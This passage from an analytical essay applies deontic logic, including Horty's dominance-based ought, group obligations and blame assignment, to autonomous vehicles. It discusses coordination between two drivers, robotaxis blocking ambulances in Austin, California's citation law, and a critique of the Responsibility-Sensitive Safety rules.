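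"Given that β continues, α ought to swerve" also differs from "if β continues, then α ought to swerve". The second statement uses the ordinary ⊙, which compares all the histories and yields no duty to swerve, so the statement is false on h₁ and h₄, where β continues. α therefore can't infer a plain duty to swerve from the conditional duty and the fact that β is continuing.

The duty becomes unconditional if α can still choose at a later moment, when β's course is settled. β's course is then the same on every remaining history, so only α's choice matters. But suppose β commits to a course a tenth of a second before α does, and α's sensors haven't yet registered it. Under DAU, α ought to swerve if β has continued and to continue if β has swerved. α knows that it ought to avoid the collision, because that is its duty in both cases, but it doesn't know which action will avoid it.

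*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses puzzles of this kind, which come from Horty. In one, β hides a coin under its hand, and α can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong one wins nothing, and refraining earns €5. The only optimal action is to bet on whichever side faces up. Either way, α ought to bet, and α knows this. So when β moves first, DAU produces the duty to gamble that Horty designed it to avoid.

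They solve this by adding a second, subjective "ought", which compares each action across all the situations the agent can't tell apart. A bet on heads is then worth 10 or 0, and refraining is worth 5 in both situations, so the duty to bet disappears. For the two drivers, swerving is worth 1 or 0 and continuing 0 or 1, so again α has no subjective duty to do either. Since sensors always lag a little, I think a planner needs this subjective version even for nearly simultaneous choices.

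### Making one safe outcome better

The drivers would still have no duties if one safe outcome were better than the other. Suppose a firm verge on α's side of the road raises the value of h₁ from 1 to 2, making it better than h₃. Swerving is then better for α if β continues (2 against 0), but continuing is better if β swerves (1 against 0). Neither action dominates, so α has no duty to swerve, and β similarly has no duty to continue. Raising h₁ to a million wouldn't change this, because dominance depends only on which histories are better, not on how much better they are.

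The Meinong–Chisholm reduction gives a different answer. The only best history is now h₁, so α ought to swerve and β ought to continue. Even in DAU, the two drivers together have a duty to bring about h₁. But if α swerves for this reason, it is gambling that β will continue.

α would have a duty to swerve only if the bad outcome of swerving improved. If the road were wide enough for both cars to swerve safely, h₂ would also be worth 1. Swerving would then dominate, because it would be as good as continuing if β swerves and better if β continues.

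### Whether the logic yields too few duties

McNamara objects that DAU yields far too few duties. Suppose you have promised to be somewhere and can get there only by driving. At every junction on the way, another driver could run a red light and kill you. On histories where that happens, staying at home would have been better, so driving doesn't dominate staying at home, and under DAU you have no duty to keep your appointment. For the same reason, a robotaxi has no duty to collect its passenger, or even to move off at a green light. People routinely act in such situations without knowing numerical probabilities, so McNamara concludes that they must rely on more than dominance, or on something else altogether.

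For the two drivers, though, I think the lack of a duty is correct. Their positions are symmetrical when both safe outcomes are worth 1, so if α had a duty to swerve based on the values alone, β would have the same duty, and they would crash if both complied. The same goes for a duty to continue. Something other than the values has to distinguish the drivers, such as a traffic rule or a message between them.

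The robotaxi's case is different because the missing information is easy to state. Given that the other drivers stop at red, the taxi ought to go, and DAU can express this as a conditional obligation. But DAU has no rule for deciding which conditions a car may assume, so the designer has to provide one.

I find the objection most convincing in the case of the blind bend. Overtaking is better than staying behind if the road is clear, so staying behind doesn't dominate it. Overtaking would still be permissible if the value of a head-on collision were lowered from 0 to minus a million. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid this in their own overtaking example by giving every history in which the car stays in its lane a higher value than every history in which it overtakes, so the car ought to stay behind. But the caution then comes from the designer's numbers, which rank even uneventful overtaking below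 following a slow car.

Another option is to replace dominance with a stronger way of ranking actions. According to McNamara, Horty avoided probabilities because they are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other agents' choices. Later logics, such as the one in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), use expected value. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention two rules that need no probabilities, maximin and minimal regret. Maximin picks the action whose worst outcome is best, so the car stays behind the lorry. But under the same rule the robotaxi stays in its depot, and the two drivers' options can't be ranked because the worst outcome of each is a collision.

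Minimal regret works better for the drivers when h₁ is worth 2. An action's regret in a state is the difference between its value and that of the best action in that state, and the rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. For α, the largest regret is 1 for swerving and 2 for continuing, so α swerves. For β, it is 2 for swerving and 1 for continuing, so β continues, and the two pass safely without communicating. This depends on both cars using the same values. If β's manufacturer had assigned 2 to h₃ and 1 to h₁, β would have swerved too, and they would have crashed.

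## What a group of vehicles ought to do together

When the two drivers meet on the one-lane road, it ought to be that they don't collide. The duty that would prevent a collision belongs to the pair, and neither driver has such a duty individually. In *Group Oughts*, Horty (2001) extended his account of what an individual agent ought to do so that it also covers groups, adding very little to the formal theory.

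### Group choice and group obligation

A group's action is the intersection of one action from each member, such as K_α ∩ K_β. Independence ensures that every such combination is possible. The group's choice is the set of all these intersections.

The definition of obligation for a group is the same as for a single agent, except that a background state is now a joint action of all the agents outside the group. A group ought to see to it that A when each of its optimal (undominated) actions guarantees A. Any set of agents counts as a group, even two taxis that have never exchanged a message.

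On the one-lane road, nobody is outside the group of α and β, so only the values of the histories matter:

| Group action | History | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α swerves, β continues | h₁ | 1 |
| both swerve | h₂ | 0 |
| α continues, β swerves | h₃ | 1 |
| both continue | h₄ | 0 |

The optimal group actions are those that lead to h₁ and h₃. Exactly one driver swerves on each of these histories, so the pair ought to see to it that exactly one of them swerves. The pair has no duty to make either α or β in particular the one who swerves.

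What a group ought to do can differ from what ought to be. Suppose the road is so icy that the two cars may slide into each other even when exactly one driver swerves. They don't collide on the best histories, so it still ought to be that they don't collide. But the pair can no longer guarantee this, so they have no duty to guarantee it. They still have a duty to see to it that exactly one of them swerves, since that is the best they can do.

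### Which duties pass between a group and its members

A designer's job would be easier if they could derive each car's duties from the group's, or the group's duties from the cars'. *The irreducibility of collective obligations* (Tamminga and Hindriks, 2019) examines which of these inferences are valid. It uses a simplified version of Horty's logic in which every outcome is either ideal (1) or not (0), and it compares only duties that hold at the same moment and come from the same values.

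| Principle | Valid? |
|---|---|
| If a member sees to it that A, so does the group | yes |
| If the group sees to it that A, so does each member | no |
| If the group ought to see to it that A, so ought each member | no |
| If a member ought to see to it that A, so ought the group | no |
| A group and one of its members never have opposite duties | yes |
| Two groups with no common member never have opposite duties | yes |
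| Two groups with a common member never have opposite duties | no |

The two drivers are a counterexample to both inferences from group to member. On h₁, they together see to it that there is no collision, though neither does so alone. They also have a duty to ensure this together, though neither has that duty alone.

A member's duty can also fail to pass up to the group. Suppose a cyclist has fallen, and either of two passing cars can shield the cyclist from the traffic behind by stopping:

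| | β stops | β drives on |
|---|---|---|
| α stops | 1 | 1 |
| α drives on | 1 | 0 |

Stopping dominates driving on for each car, so α and β each ought to stop. The pair, however, has three optimal actions, and in one of them α drives on while β stops. The pair therefore has a duty to see to it that at least one car stops, but no duty to see to it that α does.

These individual duties disappear if the designer adds even a small penalty for delay. If one car stopping is worth 10, both stopping 9 and neither stopping 0, then α does better by driving on when β stops. Stopping no longer dominates, so neither car has a duty to stop. As with the two drivers, the duty is then one that only the pair can have.

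The ban on opposite duties between a group and its member is more reassuring, and the proof shows what it depends on. Suppose α ought to see to it that A, while a group containing α ought to see to it that A is false. Any optimal action of the group makes A false, so α's part in it cannot be one of α's own optimal actions, which all guarantee A. Some optimal action of α therefore dominates that part. If α switches to this action and the other members keep their parts, the group does at least as well as before, and A is true. The new group action is not optimal, because every optimal group action makes A false. Some other group action therefore beats it, and hence also beats the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original was optimal.

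"At least as well" must mean the same thing for α and for the group in this argument. If the car's maker uses one set of values for the car and a regulator uses another for the group, the proof no longer works, and the car's duty may contradict the group's.

Two groups that share a member can have opposite duties even when everybody has the same values. The following case has the same structure as a counterexample that Tamminga and Hindriks take from Kooi and Tamminga. A van, γ, is blocking a street, and an ambulance needs to pass. The van can pull in on the left, which works if α makes room there, or on the right, which works if β does.

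If γ pulls left and α makes room, the ambulance gets through whatever β does. No other joint action of α and γ guarantees this, so they ought to see to it that γ pulls left. By the same reasoning, β and γ ought to see to it that γ pulls right, but γ can't do both. The group of all three has a duty to let the ambulance through, but no duty to do so on a particular side.

A designer who specified duties for each pair of vehicles would give the van contradictory instructions. Individual duties solve the problem. For each of α and β, making room dominates not making room, and if both make room, the van can pull in on either side. So before concluding that the vehicles need to coordinate, it is worth checking whether the group would succeed if every member took one of its individually best actions.

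### Plans that give each member a part

The two drivers lack a group plan, which Tamminga and Hindriks define as a non-empty set of the group's optimal actions. The members adopt the plan, and each knows that the others have adopted it, knows that they know, and so on. Each then has a member obligation, a duty to do its part in one of the plan's actions.

If the plan contains only h₁, α must swerve and β must continue, and they pass safely. A plan that contains both h₁ and h₃ amounts to agreeing that one of them will swerve. If both swerve, they crash, even though each has done its part in one of the planned actions.

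Tamminga and Hindriks exclude such plans by requiring a plan to be closed, which means that any mixture of the members' parts is itself one of the actions in the plan. A plan with a single action is always closed. The plan {h₁, h₃} isn't, because α's part in h₁ and β's part in h₃ combine to give h₂. If a plan is closed and every member does its part, the group fulfils its obligation.

A member obligation differs from an individual one. Under the plan {h₁}, α may not continue, although continuing is one of the best actions available to α alone. In the case of the fallen cyclist, the cars could adopt a plan in which β stops and α drives on. By driving on, α then meets its member obligation but breaks its individual duty to stop. This doesn't contradict the ban on opposite duties, because the pair has no duty to make α drive on. The plan only selects one of several good group actions. But a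 car that checked its manoeuvres against individual duties alone would reject its part in the plan.

A convention can serve as a plan that the drivers adopted before they met. "The car heading north swerves" settles which driver swerves by a fact that both can observe. "Swerve unless the other car does" is useless because each driver must still work out what the other will do. Even a good convention works only if every manufacturer programs it and each driver knows that the other cars have it.

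Vehicles can form a plan on the spot by communicating. If α announces that it will swerve, β receives the message and α does swerve, then β ought to continue. If the message doesn't arrive, α has committed itself to swerving but β has no new information. If both announce at the same instant that they will swerve, they still have no coordinated plan and have less time to make one.

### When others may not comply

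A car often has neither a plan nor a message, only a rulebook and the assumption that others obey it. Suppose the rulebook contains three rules:

- β ought to continue.
- If β continues, α ought to swerve.
- If β swerves, α ought to continue.

There are two ways to derive α's duty from these rules. Deontic detachment applies a conditional duty when its condition ought to be true. Since β ought to continue, and α ought to swerve if β continues, α ought to swerve. Factual detachment applies a conditional duty when its condition is actually true, so if β swerves, α ought to continue. Pigozzi and van der Torre show that a logic which accepts both can derive contradictory duties from a consistent set of rules. Here, if β swerves, α would have a duty both to swerve and to continue.

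They list deriving duties when agents can't assume that others will comply as a separate challenge for deontic logic. This is especially hard when agents choose simultaneously, because α doesn't know what β is doing and so can't use factual detachment. Deontic detachment gives α an answer in time, but only by assuming that β will do its duty. If β breaks the rule and swerves, α will collide with it by following the derived duty.

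This assumption is built into standard deontic logic. In the Austin example, the Waymo's duty to wait followed, by axiom K, from the Zoox's duty to reverse. If the Zoox doesn't reverse, the Waymo helps keep the street blocked by waiting.

How much harm a false assumption does depends on what else the car could have done. On the one-lane road, α has no action that is safe regardless of what β does, so relying on β to follow the rule is no more reckless than any alternative. In the case of the fallen cyclist, α can protect the cyclist by stopping, whatever β does. If α drives on because the plan tells β to stop, and β's brakes fail, nobody shields the cyclist. As long as delay doesn't matter, a plan for both cars to stop is better, because it is also optimal for the pair and still works if one of them fails. A cautious designer would let a car rely on others only where it cannot protect people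 without them.

### Luck and the duty that neither driver broke

On both h₁ and h₂, α swerves with the same information and for the same reasons. Everyone is safe on h₁, but there is a crash on h₂ because β swerves too. Philosophers call it moral luck when our judgement of an agent depends on factors outside the agent's control.

Horty's two readings of "ought" differ on whether this luck can make α break its duty. On the orthodox reading, whether α fulfils its duty depends on what β did, so α fulfils it on h₁ and breaks it on h₂. On the dominance reading, α breaks no duty on either history. Pigozzi and van der Torre conclude that on the dominance reading α may regret the choice after a crash but doesn't deserve blame for it, since either choice could have led to a collision.

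If two drivers without a plan crash, neither is individually at fault, but the pair has broken its duty to see to it that exactly one driver swerves. Tamminga and Hindriks argue that an agent or group is blameworthy only if it has failed to fulfil an obligation, though an excuse may still remove the blame. The pair meets this condition, but neither driver does.

Tamminga and Hindriks argue that statements about what groups ought to do are not equivalent to statements about what individuals ought to do, since neither kind can be inferred from the other. They reach this conclusion while assuming that a group is just a set of individuals and a group action just a combination of individual actions. These assumptions concede a lot to those who think the pair's failure is nothing beyond the failures of its members.

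Tamminga and Hindriks give several reasons to reject the individualist view that, once the drivers have a plan, the group's duty consists of its members' duties. If every member does its part, the group is guaranteed to succeed only if the plan is closed. The group can also succeed when every member breaks its member obligation. Under the plan {h₁}, if α continues and β swerves, both break their obligations but pass each other safely on h₃. Member obligations also refer to the group, because nobody can work out α's part without first knowing what the pair ought to do.

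In *Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency*, Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte ask whether every statement about groups has an equivalent about individuals that is true in exactly the same circumstances in every model. They compare 27 formal languages, which differ in whether they can describe the acts and obligations of groups, only those of individuals, or neither. Some statements about group acts and group obligations have no equivalent in terms of group acts and individual obligations. They also cite a stronger result, that "the group performs an admissible action" has no equivalent about individuals even if we add background laws about individuals.

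These results concern logical equivalence and don't establish that a pair of cars can deserve blame as a person can. But they mean that an investigator could check each car's log against that car's own duties, find no violations, and miss the pair's failure. If the cars had a plan, the investigator should check whether it was closed. If it was, at least one car didn't do its part. If it wasn't, every car may have done its part, in which case the fault lies in the plan.

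### Blame between two synchronous agents

Kharraz and colleagues assign blame in a more mechanical way. Each norm in their logic names one party as its main subject. If a norm on party p concerning action a is violated, the blame falls as follows:

- Obligation: p is to blame if p doesn't attempt a. If p attempts it and the other party doesn't, the other party is to blame.
- Prohibition: p is to blame if both parties attempt a.
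- Permission: the other party is to blame if p attempts a and the other party doesn't enable it.

In Kharraz and colleagues' factory example, the robot that twice failed to help with the lift is to blame. But if the other robot had given up after one attempt, it would have been to blame instead, because it was the main subject of the obligation to lift and hadn't attempted the second lift. They reason that a party that doesn't try releases the other from having to cooperate.

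Applied to the two drivers, the logic can forbid α to continue and β to swerve. A prohibition here is violated only when both drivers attempt the forbidden action, so a violation occurs exactly when they crash. If both continue, α is to blame, and if both swerve, β is. On h₃, where α continues and β swerves, nobody is to blame, whereas under the plan {h₁} both would have broken their member obligations.

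The two prohibitions therefore express the pair's duty exactly and also identify a culprit for each crash, but the culprit depends on the labels, which determine the driver each prohibition applies to. If the designer makes β the subject of the prohibition on continuing, β is blamed for the same head-on crash. If the designer writes that prohibition for each driver, both are blamed. Whoever writes the norms decides who is at fault, and the logic only applies that decision, so a fair verdict depends on both drivers having known the labels beforehand.

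If a contract both obliges and forbids the same party to do the same thing at the same step, no behaviour can satisfy it, so Kharraz and colleagues avoid blaming either party for the violation. They assign blame based only on which party's action or inaction caused a violation, and don't consider intention or moral responsibility. Their logic handles only two parties.

### The blocked ambulances in Austin

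Seven months before the three robotaxis jammed a street in Austin, Waymo's cars blocked emergency crews responding to a shooting there. The shooting, on West Sixth Street early on March 1, 2026, killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15. Officials described two blockages to a council meeting in April, according to the Austin Chronicle. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. Minutes later, firefighters found four or five Waymos stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police spent several minutes waving at the cars to continue south, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

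A widely shared video shows a single car. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. An officer eventually got in and drove it away. The head of the ambulance service said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that the service didn't believe the incident had affected any patient.

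The cars should not have been in the area by then. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* explains that during major emergencies, the city emails the companies and asks them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour or more. In the station's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, council member Paige Ellis said the exclusion took effect about half an hour after the warning. An ambulance commander told the April meeting that the zone was also much smaller than the city expected. Waymo has since changed its procedure and says its zones now match or exceed the city's request.

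The blockage on Nueces Street concerns the obligations of one car, not a group. The car was in the way, and if it could have safely cleared the street whatever anyone else did, it ought to have done so.

In the queue at Sixth and Guadalupe, the car at the front failed in an individual duty by standing still if it had open road ahead. The cars behind could not clear the junction until it moved, so waiting may have been the best they could do. If the cars were instead blocking one another, perhaps none of them could have guaranteed the ambulances a way through alone. In both cases, the cars as a group had a duty to let the ambulances pass, provided that some combination of their manoeuvres would have made way. The cars left once remote staff became involved, which suggests that such a combination existed.

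The two drivers on the one-lane road can say that they had no plan and no time to make one. This excuse is much weaker for Waymo's cars. Tamminga and Hindriks cite the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide what to do. A fleet is far from random, because one company writes the software for every car and can give each one its part in advance, for instance by making an officer's hand signals override the traffic light. A police lieutenant told the council that autonomous vehicles were complying more with traffic signals than with officers' directions, and that the department had noticed their trouble with human traffic control since July 2023. So whichever car was at the front, the company could supply a plan and had warning that it needed one.

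Kharraz and colleagues' logic gives a simpler verdict. If the crews had strong permission to get through the junction, the cars' side violated the norm and was to blame each time the crews tried to get through and the cars stood still. Because the logic has only two parties, it treats all the Waymos as one and can't distinguish the front car from those stuck behind it. It can, however, record a repair. If the rules had accepted remote assistance as a remedy, the cars' eventual departure would have satisfied the contract, but the violation would still have counted in that party's "mistake score".

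Moral luck affects the Austin case too. The blocked ambulance took another route and other crews were already on the scene, but the car on Nueces Street was responsible for neither. Someone who judged only by the effect on patients would find little to criticise, even though the car would have behaved the same way, and its planning would have been just as poor, if a patient's life had depended on that ambulance.

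### Citing the company

The problem is wider than one night in Austin. In July 2026, US road safety regulators identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that the makers fix it (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). Texas decided to require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

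California has gone further in settling who is responsible for a violation. Under Assembly Bill 1777, in force since July 1, 2026, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer or operator when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that manufacturers must be able to direct their cars away from a restricted area within two minutes of an emergency request. The half-hour delay that Ellis described in Austin would have exceeded that limit.

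The notices carry no fine. As Popular Science explains, they go into the records of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, and regulators consider them when deciding whether a company may keep its permit. This resembles a mistake score kept for a whole fleet. A single notice has little effect on the company, but a long series could stop it from operating.

For a fleet like Waymo's, citing the company is a good practical way to handle group responsibility. The two-minute rule makes the company responsible for clearing an area, so nobody needs to determine which car in a queue could have moved first. The company is also the only party that can give all of the cars a plan. Responsibility is less clear when several companies divide the work. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Popular Science that one company could develop the driving system, another install it and a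 third buy the cars. "Manufacturer or operator" might then describe several companies, each able to blame the others.

The notices also work poorly for a jam involving cars from different companies, such as the one in October with Waymo, Zoox and Tesla. An officer in California can cite a company for a violation by its car. But if no car broke a rule, there is no violation to cite, even though the three cars together failed to clear the street, and no single company is responsible for all three as Waymo is for its fleet. The law could cover such a failure only if a rule specified in advance which car must give way, because a car that didn't would then have violated its own duty.

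## Right of way and responsible driving written as obligations

Cars from different companies need shared rules for yielding to one another. The best-known attempt to write them is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published in 2017 by Mobileye, a maker of self-driving systems then owned by Intel. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of RSS into Horty's logic, DAU, to see what it implies. They found gaps in RSS, but some of their own formulas are also wrong.

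### Five rules and a sixth

No car can rule out every accident. On a busy motorway, a car in the middle lane can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore require only that a car never cause an accident. They interpret the "duty of care" in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when they could harm others. Their interpretation has to match how people understand the law, it must not make cars so timid that they block traffic, and engineers must be able to prove that a car complies. It has five rules:

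1. Don't hit a car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a sixth, which they take from a passage about overcautious driving. A car changing lanes need not wait for a gap so large that no other vehicle has to adjust.

They leave out rules 4 and 5 as too vague to formalise. The slogans are too vague, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define both rules mathematically. Under rule 4, a car must assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any speed that is reasonable there. Under rule 5, it must look for a manoeuvre that would avoid the collision if the other car carried on as it is, without breaching its own duties to everyone else.

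Rule 5 seems well suited to DAU because it links what a car can do to what it must do. Let A be "if the other car carries on as it is, nobody crashes". Then the core of the rule is that α ought to guarantee A if it can, written ∃[α cstit: A] → ⊙[α cstit: A], where ∃ means "on at least one history".

### Not hitting the car ahead

In RSS, the first rule becomes a minimum distance. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, at a rate a_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a_acc, and then brakes at a rate of at least a_min. If the rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f, the minimum distance is

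d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. For example, let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and rates of 2 for a_acc, 5 for a_min and 8 for a_max (in metres per second squared). The minimum distance is then about 29 metres. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping dead, it would be about 54 metres.

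A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The cars must then make what RSS calls a proper response, which for the rear car in a queue means braking once ρ has passed. A car that doesn't respond properly is responsible for any crash that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car responds properly, no cars collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this result for cars in a single line, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software controlling moving objects.

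Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave these distances to the motion planner and compare two versions of the first rule, where φ means "α collides with the car ahead":

- RSS1: ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ]. α ought to ensure that there is no collision.
- RSS1r: ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]. α ought to refrain from deliberately ensuring a collision.

In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas preferred RSS1r to RSS1 because they thought RSS1 would remain in force even when a collision was unavoidable. They corrected this in their 2021 paper. In DAU, "ought" implies "can", so RSS1 lapses automatically when nobody can meet it, while RSS1r remains true but requires nothing.

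The two versions differ more when a collision is possible but not certain. Suppose α is following a lorry and can keep its distance or tailgate, while the lorry may or may not brake hard:

| | lorry keeps its speed | lorry brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| α keeps its distance | 10 | 10 |
| α tailgates | 10 | 0 (collision) |

Keeping a distance from the lorry dominates tailgating it and guarantees no collision, so RSS1 is true. But if tailgating saves a little time and is worth 11 when the lorry doesn't brake, neither action dominates the other, so tailgating is also optimal and RSS1 is false. RSS1r is true in both cases because tailgating doesn't guarantee a collision.

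Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider the leniency of RSS1r an advantage. Over a long stretch of road, hardly any single action can guarantee no collision, so RSS1 would usually fail. With RSS1r, the planner can choose any optimal action that leaves a safe future possible, and a faster, lower-level controller can then prevent a collision.

I think RSS1r is too lenient to be useful. If every collision with the car ahead has value 0 and every other history has a higher value, RSS1r is true in every model. An action that guarantees an avoidable collision has value 0 whatever the other agents do, so any action that might avoid the collision dominates it. A designer learns almost nothing by checking for RSS1r. The controller also can't make up for a gap that is already too short.

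RSS takes a middle course, which DAU can also express. Let φ be "there is a collision" and b be "the car ahead brakes no harder than a_max". The duty is ⊙[α cstit: b → ¬φ], which means that α ought to ensure that there is no collision if the car ahead stays within the assumed limit. Tailgating violates this duty, but α isn't at fault if the car ahead hits a wall and stops dead.

For the second rule, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write ⊙[α cstit: □(ψ ∨ ψ_r → ¬ψ_r)], where ψ is a cut-in that isn't reckless and ψ_r is a reckless one. The part in parentheses is equivalent to ¬ψ_r, so the formula means that α ought to ensure that it never cuts in recklessly. The □ is a problem because α's present action can't guarantee this as long as α remains free to cut in recklessly later. It would be better to drop the □ and require α, at every moment, to ensure that it doesn't cut in recklessly at that moment.

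### Who may go

The third rule was the hardest to formalise. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas began with the idea that a car takes the right of way if it proceeds although some other car hasn't given way to it. Let p_α be "α proceeds" and let G_α be "every other car gives way to α". Taking the right of way is then p_α ∧ ¬G_α, and every car has the duty

⊙[α cstit: ¬(p_α ∧ ¬G_α)].

The formula in brackets is equivalent to ¬p_α ∨ G_α, so α ought to ensure that either it stays put or everyone gives way. Suppose α is sliding on a wet road and can't stop. It proceeds on every history, so ¬p_α is false on all of them. If the duty still holds, every optimal action of α guarantees ¬p_α ∨ G_α, which it can do only by guaranteeing G_α. The sliding car therefore ought to make everyone else give way, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rightly call unreasonable.

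They replace the formula with two others. Let g_α be "α has the right of way from the others":

- Each car α has the duty ⊙[α cstit: □(¬g_α → ¬p_α)]. If it doesn't have the right of way, it doesn't proceed.
- All the cars together have the duty ⊙[Agents cstit: g_α ∨ g_β ∨ …]. They ought to ensure that somebody has the right of way.

They describe the new prohibition as more passive, but it doesn't solve the problem. "If α doesn't have the right of way, it doesn't proceed" is equivalent to "α doesn't proceed or it has the right of way", which has the same form as before. When the car slides, we can therefore use the same proof to derive that the car has a duty to ensure that it has the right of way.

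How serious this is depends on how the designer uses the formula. If the duties come from the values of the histories, a sliding car never has the absurd duty. By independence, it can't guarantee that the others give way, so under DAU it has no duty to, and the prohibition lapses. The trouble starts when a designer treats the formula as a specification that has to be true at every moment. The designer should then add a condition, so that the prohibition applies only if α can avoid proceeding:

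∃[α cstit: ¬p_α] → ⊙[α cstit: ¬g_α → ¬p_α].

The group duty is the more valuable half of the repair because, without it, all the cars could comply with the prohibition by waiting for one another forever, as the two Waymos in Miami Beach seemed to do. As with the two drivers, though, a group duty doesn't determine what any one car should do. The formula also allows more than one car to have the right of way. If α and β each wave the other through, both have the right of way and may proceed, so they can collide without breaking either rule. To prevent this, the group should ensure that *exactly* one car has the right of way where paths cross.

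RSS itself doesn't cover granting in this sense. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that traffic law already gives one route priority. A car on the main road may drive normally, without anyone's permission, as long as the car on the side road can still stop before the junction. "Given, not taken" means that priority doesn't entitle a car to crash. For example, a car with a green light must brake for a car that ran a red light and is stuck in the junction, if there is enough distance. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* explains the rule in the same way.

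However, these definitions don't ensure that traffic keeps moving. When two cars meet head-on, RSS requires both to brake to a stop. Each may then back away, but neither has to. The Waymo and the Zoox in Austin could have stayed stopped facing each other indefinitely without breaking this rule, so the group duty adds a requirement that RSS lacks.

### Permission to drive assertively

A car that waits for a perfect gap on a busy road may never change lanes. Mobileye raises the same concern in a later description of its safety methodology, with the example of a residential street where a child might run out between parked cars. The safest car would crawl and block traffic, but no human drives that slowly, because society accepts some "reasonable risk" in return for efficiency.

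Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote the sixth rule as an obligation. Given that α wants to change lanes, it ought to refrain from deliberately waiting for the right of way. In 2021 they weakened this to a permission:

P([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: χ]] / w_α).

Here w_α means "α wants to change lanes" and χ is the cautious behaviour, "α doesn't proceed until it has the right of way". The permission is true when at least one of α's optimal actions, given that it wants to change lanes, doesn't deliberately guarantee χ. α may then drive assertively without breaking a duty, but it may also wait.

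I think a permission is the right choice, because under the original obligation a car could have been at fault for staying behind a lorry for another minute instead of overtaking.

The permission contradicts the right-of-way prohibition, so a car whose goal is to change lanes can't be subject to both formulas. Under the prohibition, α ought to ensure that it never proceeds without the right of way. Since α doesn't control whether the others give way, it can ensure this only by waiting until they have done so, which is χ. If α could have pushed in instead, it waits deliberately. Every optimal action therefore deliberately guarantees χ, and α isn't permitted to do anything else.

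The contradiction comes from using the right of way in a rule about gaps. When two cars share a road, RSS regulates lane changes by distance, and the overcautious car in the original passage is waiting for a gap that won't disturb anyone else. If χ is "α doesn't move over until nobody would have to slow down", the permission no longer conflicts with the prohibition, as long as the prohibition applies only to junctions and similar places. The second rule then limits how assertive α can be.

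Suppose α is travelling at 15 metres per second and wants to move in front of β, which is travelling at 20. With the braking rates used above, RSS requires a gap of about 40 metres. Moving over 45 metres ahead of β is assertive, because β will soon have to slow down but has enough room to do so. Moving over 30 metres ahead would be reckless, because the gap is shorter than RSS requires.

### Whether a car may facilitate somebody else's crash

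Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious charge is that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident between two others. They give two examples. A car that keeps braking may cause the car behind to do the same, until a third car runs into the second. Or a car may swerve across two lanes and startle a neighbour into hitting somebody else. Let φ now be "two other cars have an accident", where the accident is one that α can facilitate in such a way. Their argument runs as follows:

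1. α facilitates the accident when it deliberately sees to it: [α dstit: φ].
2. α refrains from facilitating it when [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]].
3. Under RSS, α is responsible only for accidents between itself and another car, so it may refrain from refraining: [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]].
4. Refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so the formula in step 3 is equivalent to [α dstit: φ].
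5. RSS therefore allows α to facilitate the accident.

Step 4 is a theorem of Horty's. Suppose α has some actions that guarantee an avoidable accident and some that don't. It refrains when it takes one that doesn't. To refrain from refraining, it has to take an action that guarantees it isn't refraining, and only the actions that guarantee the accident do that. If α has no action that guarantees the accident, it can neither refrain nor refrain from refraining, so both sides of the equivalence are false.

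The logic is sound, but step 1 doesn't fit the examples. When α brakes, the car behind it, β, may brake smoothly, and the third car, γ, may stop in time. As long as the others can still avoid the crash, α's braking doesn't guarantee a crash, and [α dstit: φ] is false, even on the history where γ hits β. The formula is true only if the others cannot avoid the crash, for example because β brakes automatically and γ is already too close to stop. In that case, we would ordinarily say that α caused the crash.

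The argument therefore establishes a narrower but still bad result, that RSS allows a car to make a crash between two others inevitable by braking when it didn't need to, provided that it brakes no harder than a_max.

Read literally, Rule 5 would forbid such braking, since α can avoid an accident without causing another. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' mathematical version covers only dangerous situations between α and another car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set the rule aside as vague, although it is the one closest to their objection.

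DAU offers a simpler way to reach their conclusion. Suppose β always matches α's braking, while γ decides at the same moment as α whether to close up on β:

| | γ keeps its distance | γ closes up |
|---|---|---|
| α brakes sharply | 10 | 0 (γ hits β) |
| α slows gently | 10 | 10 |

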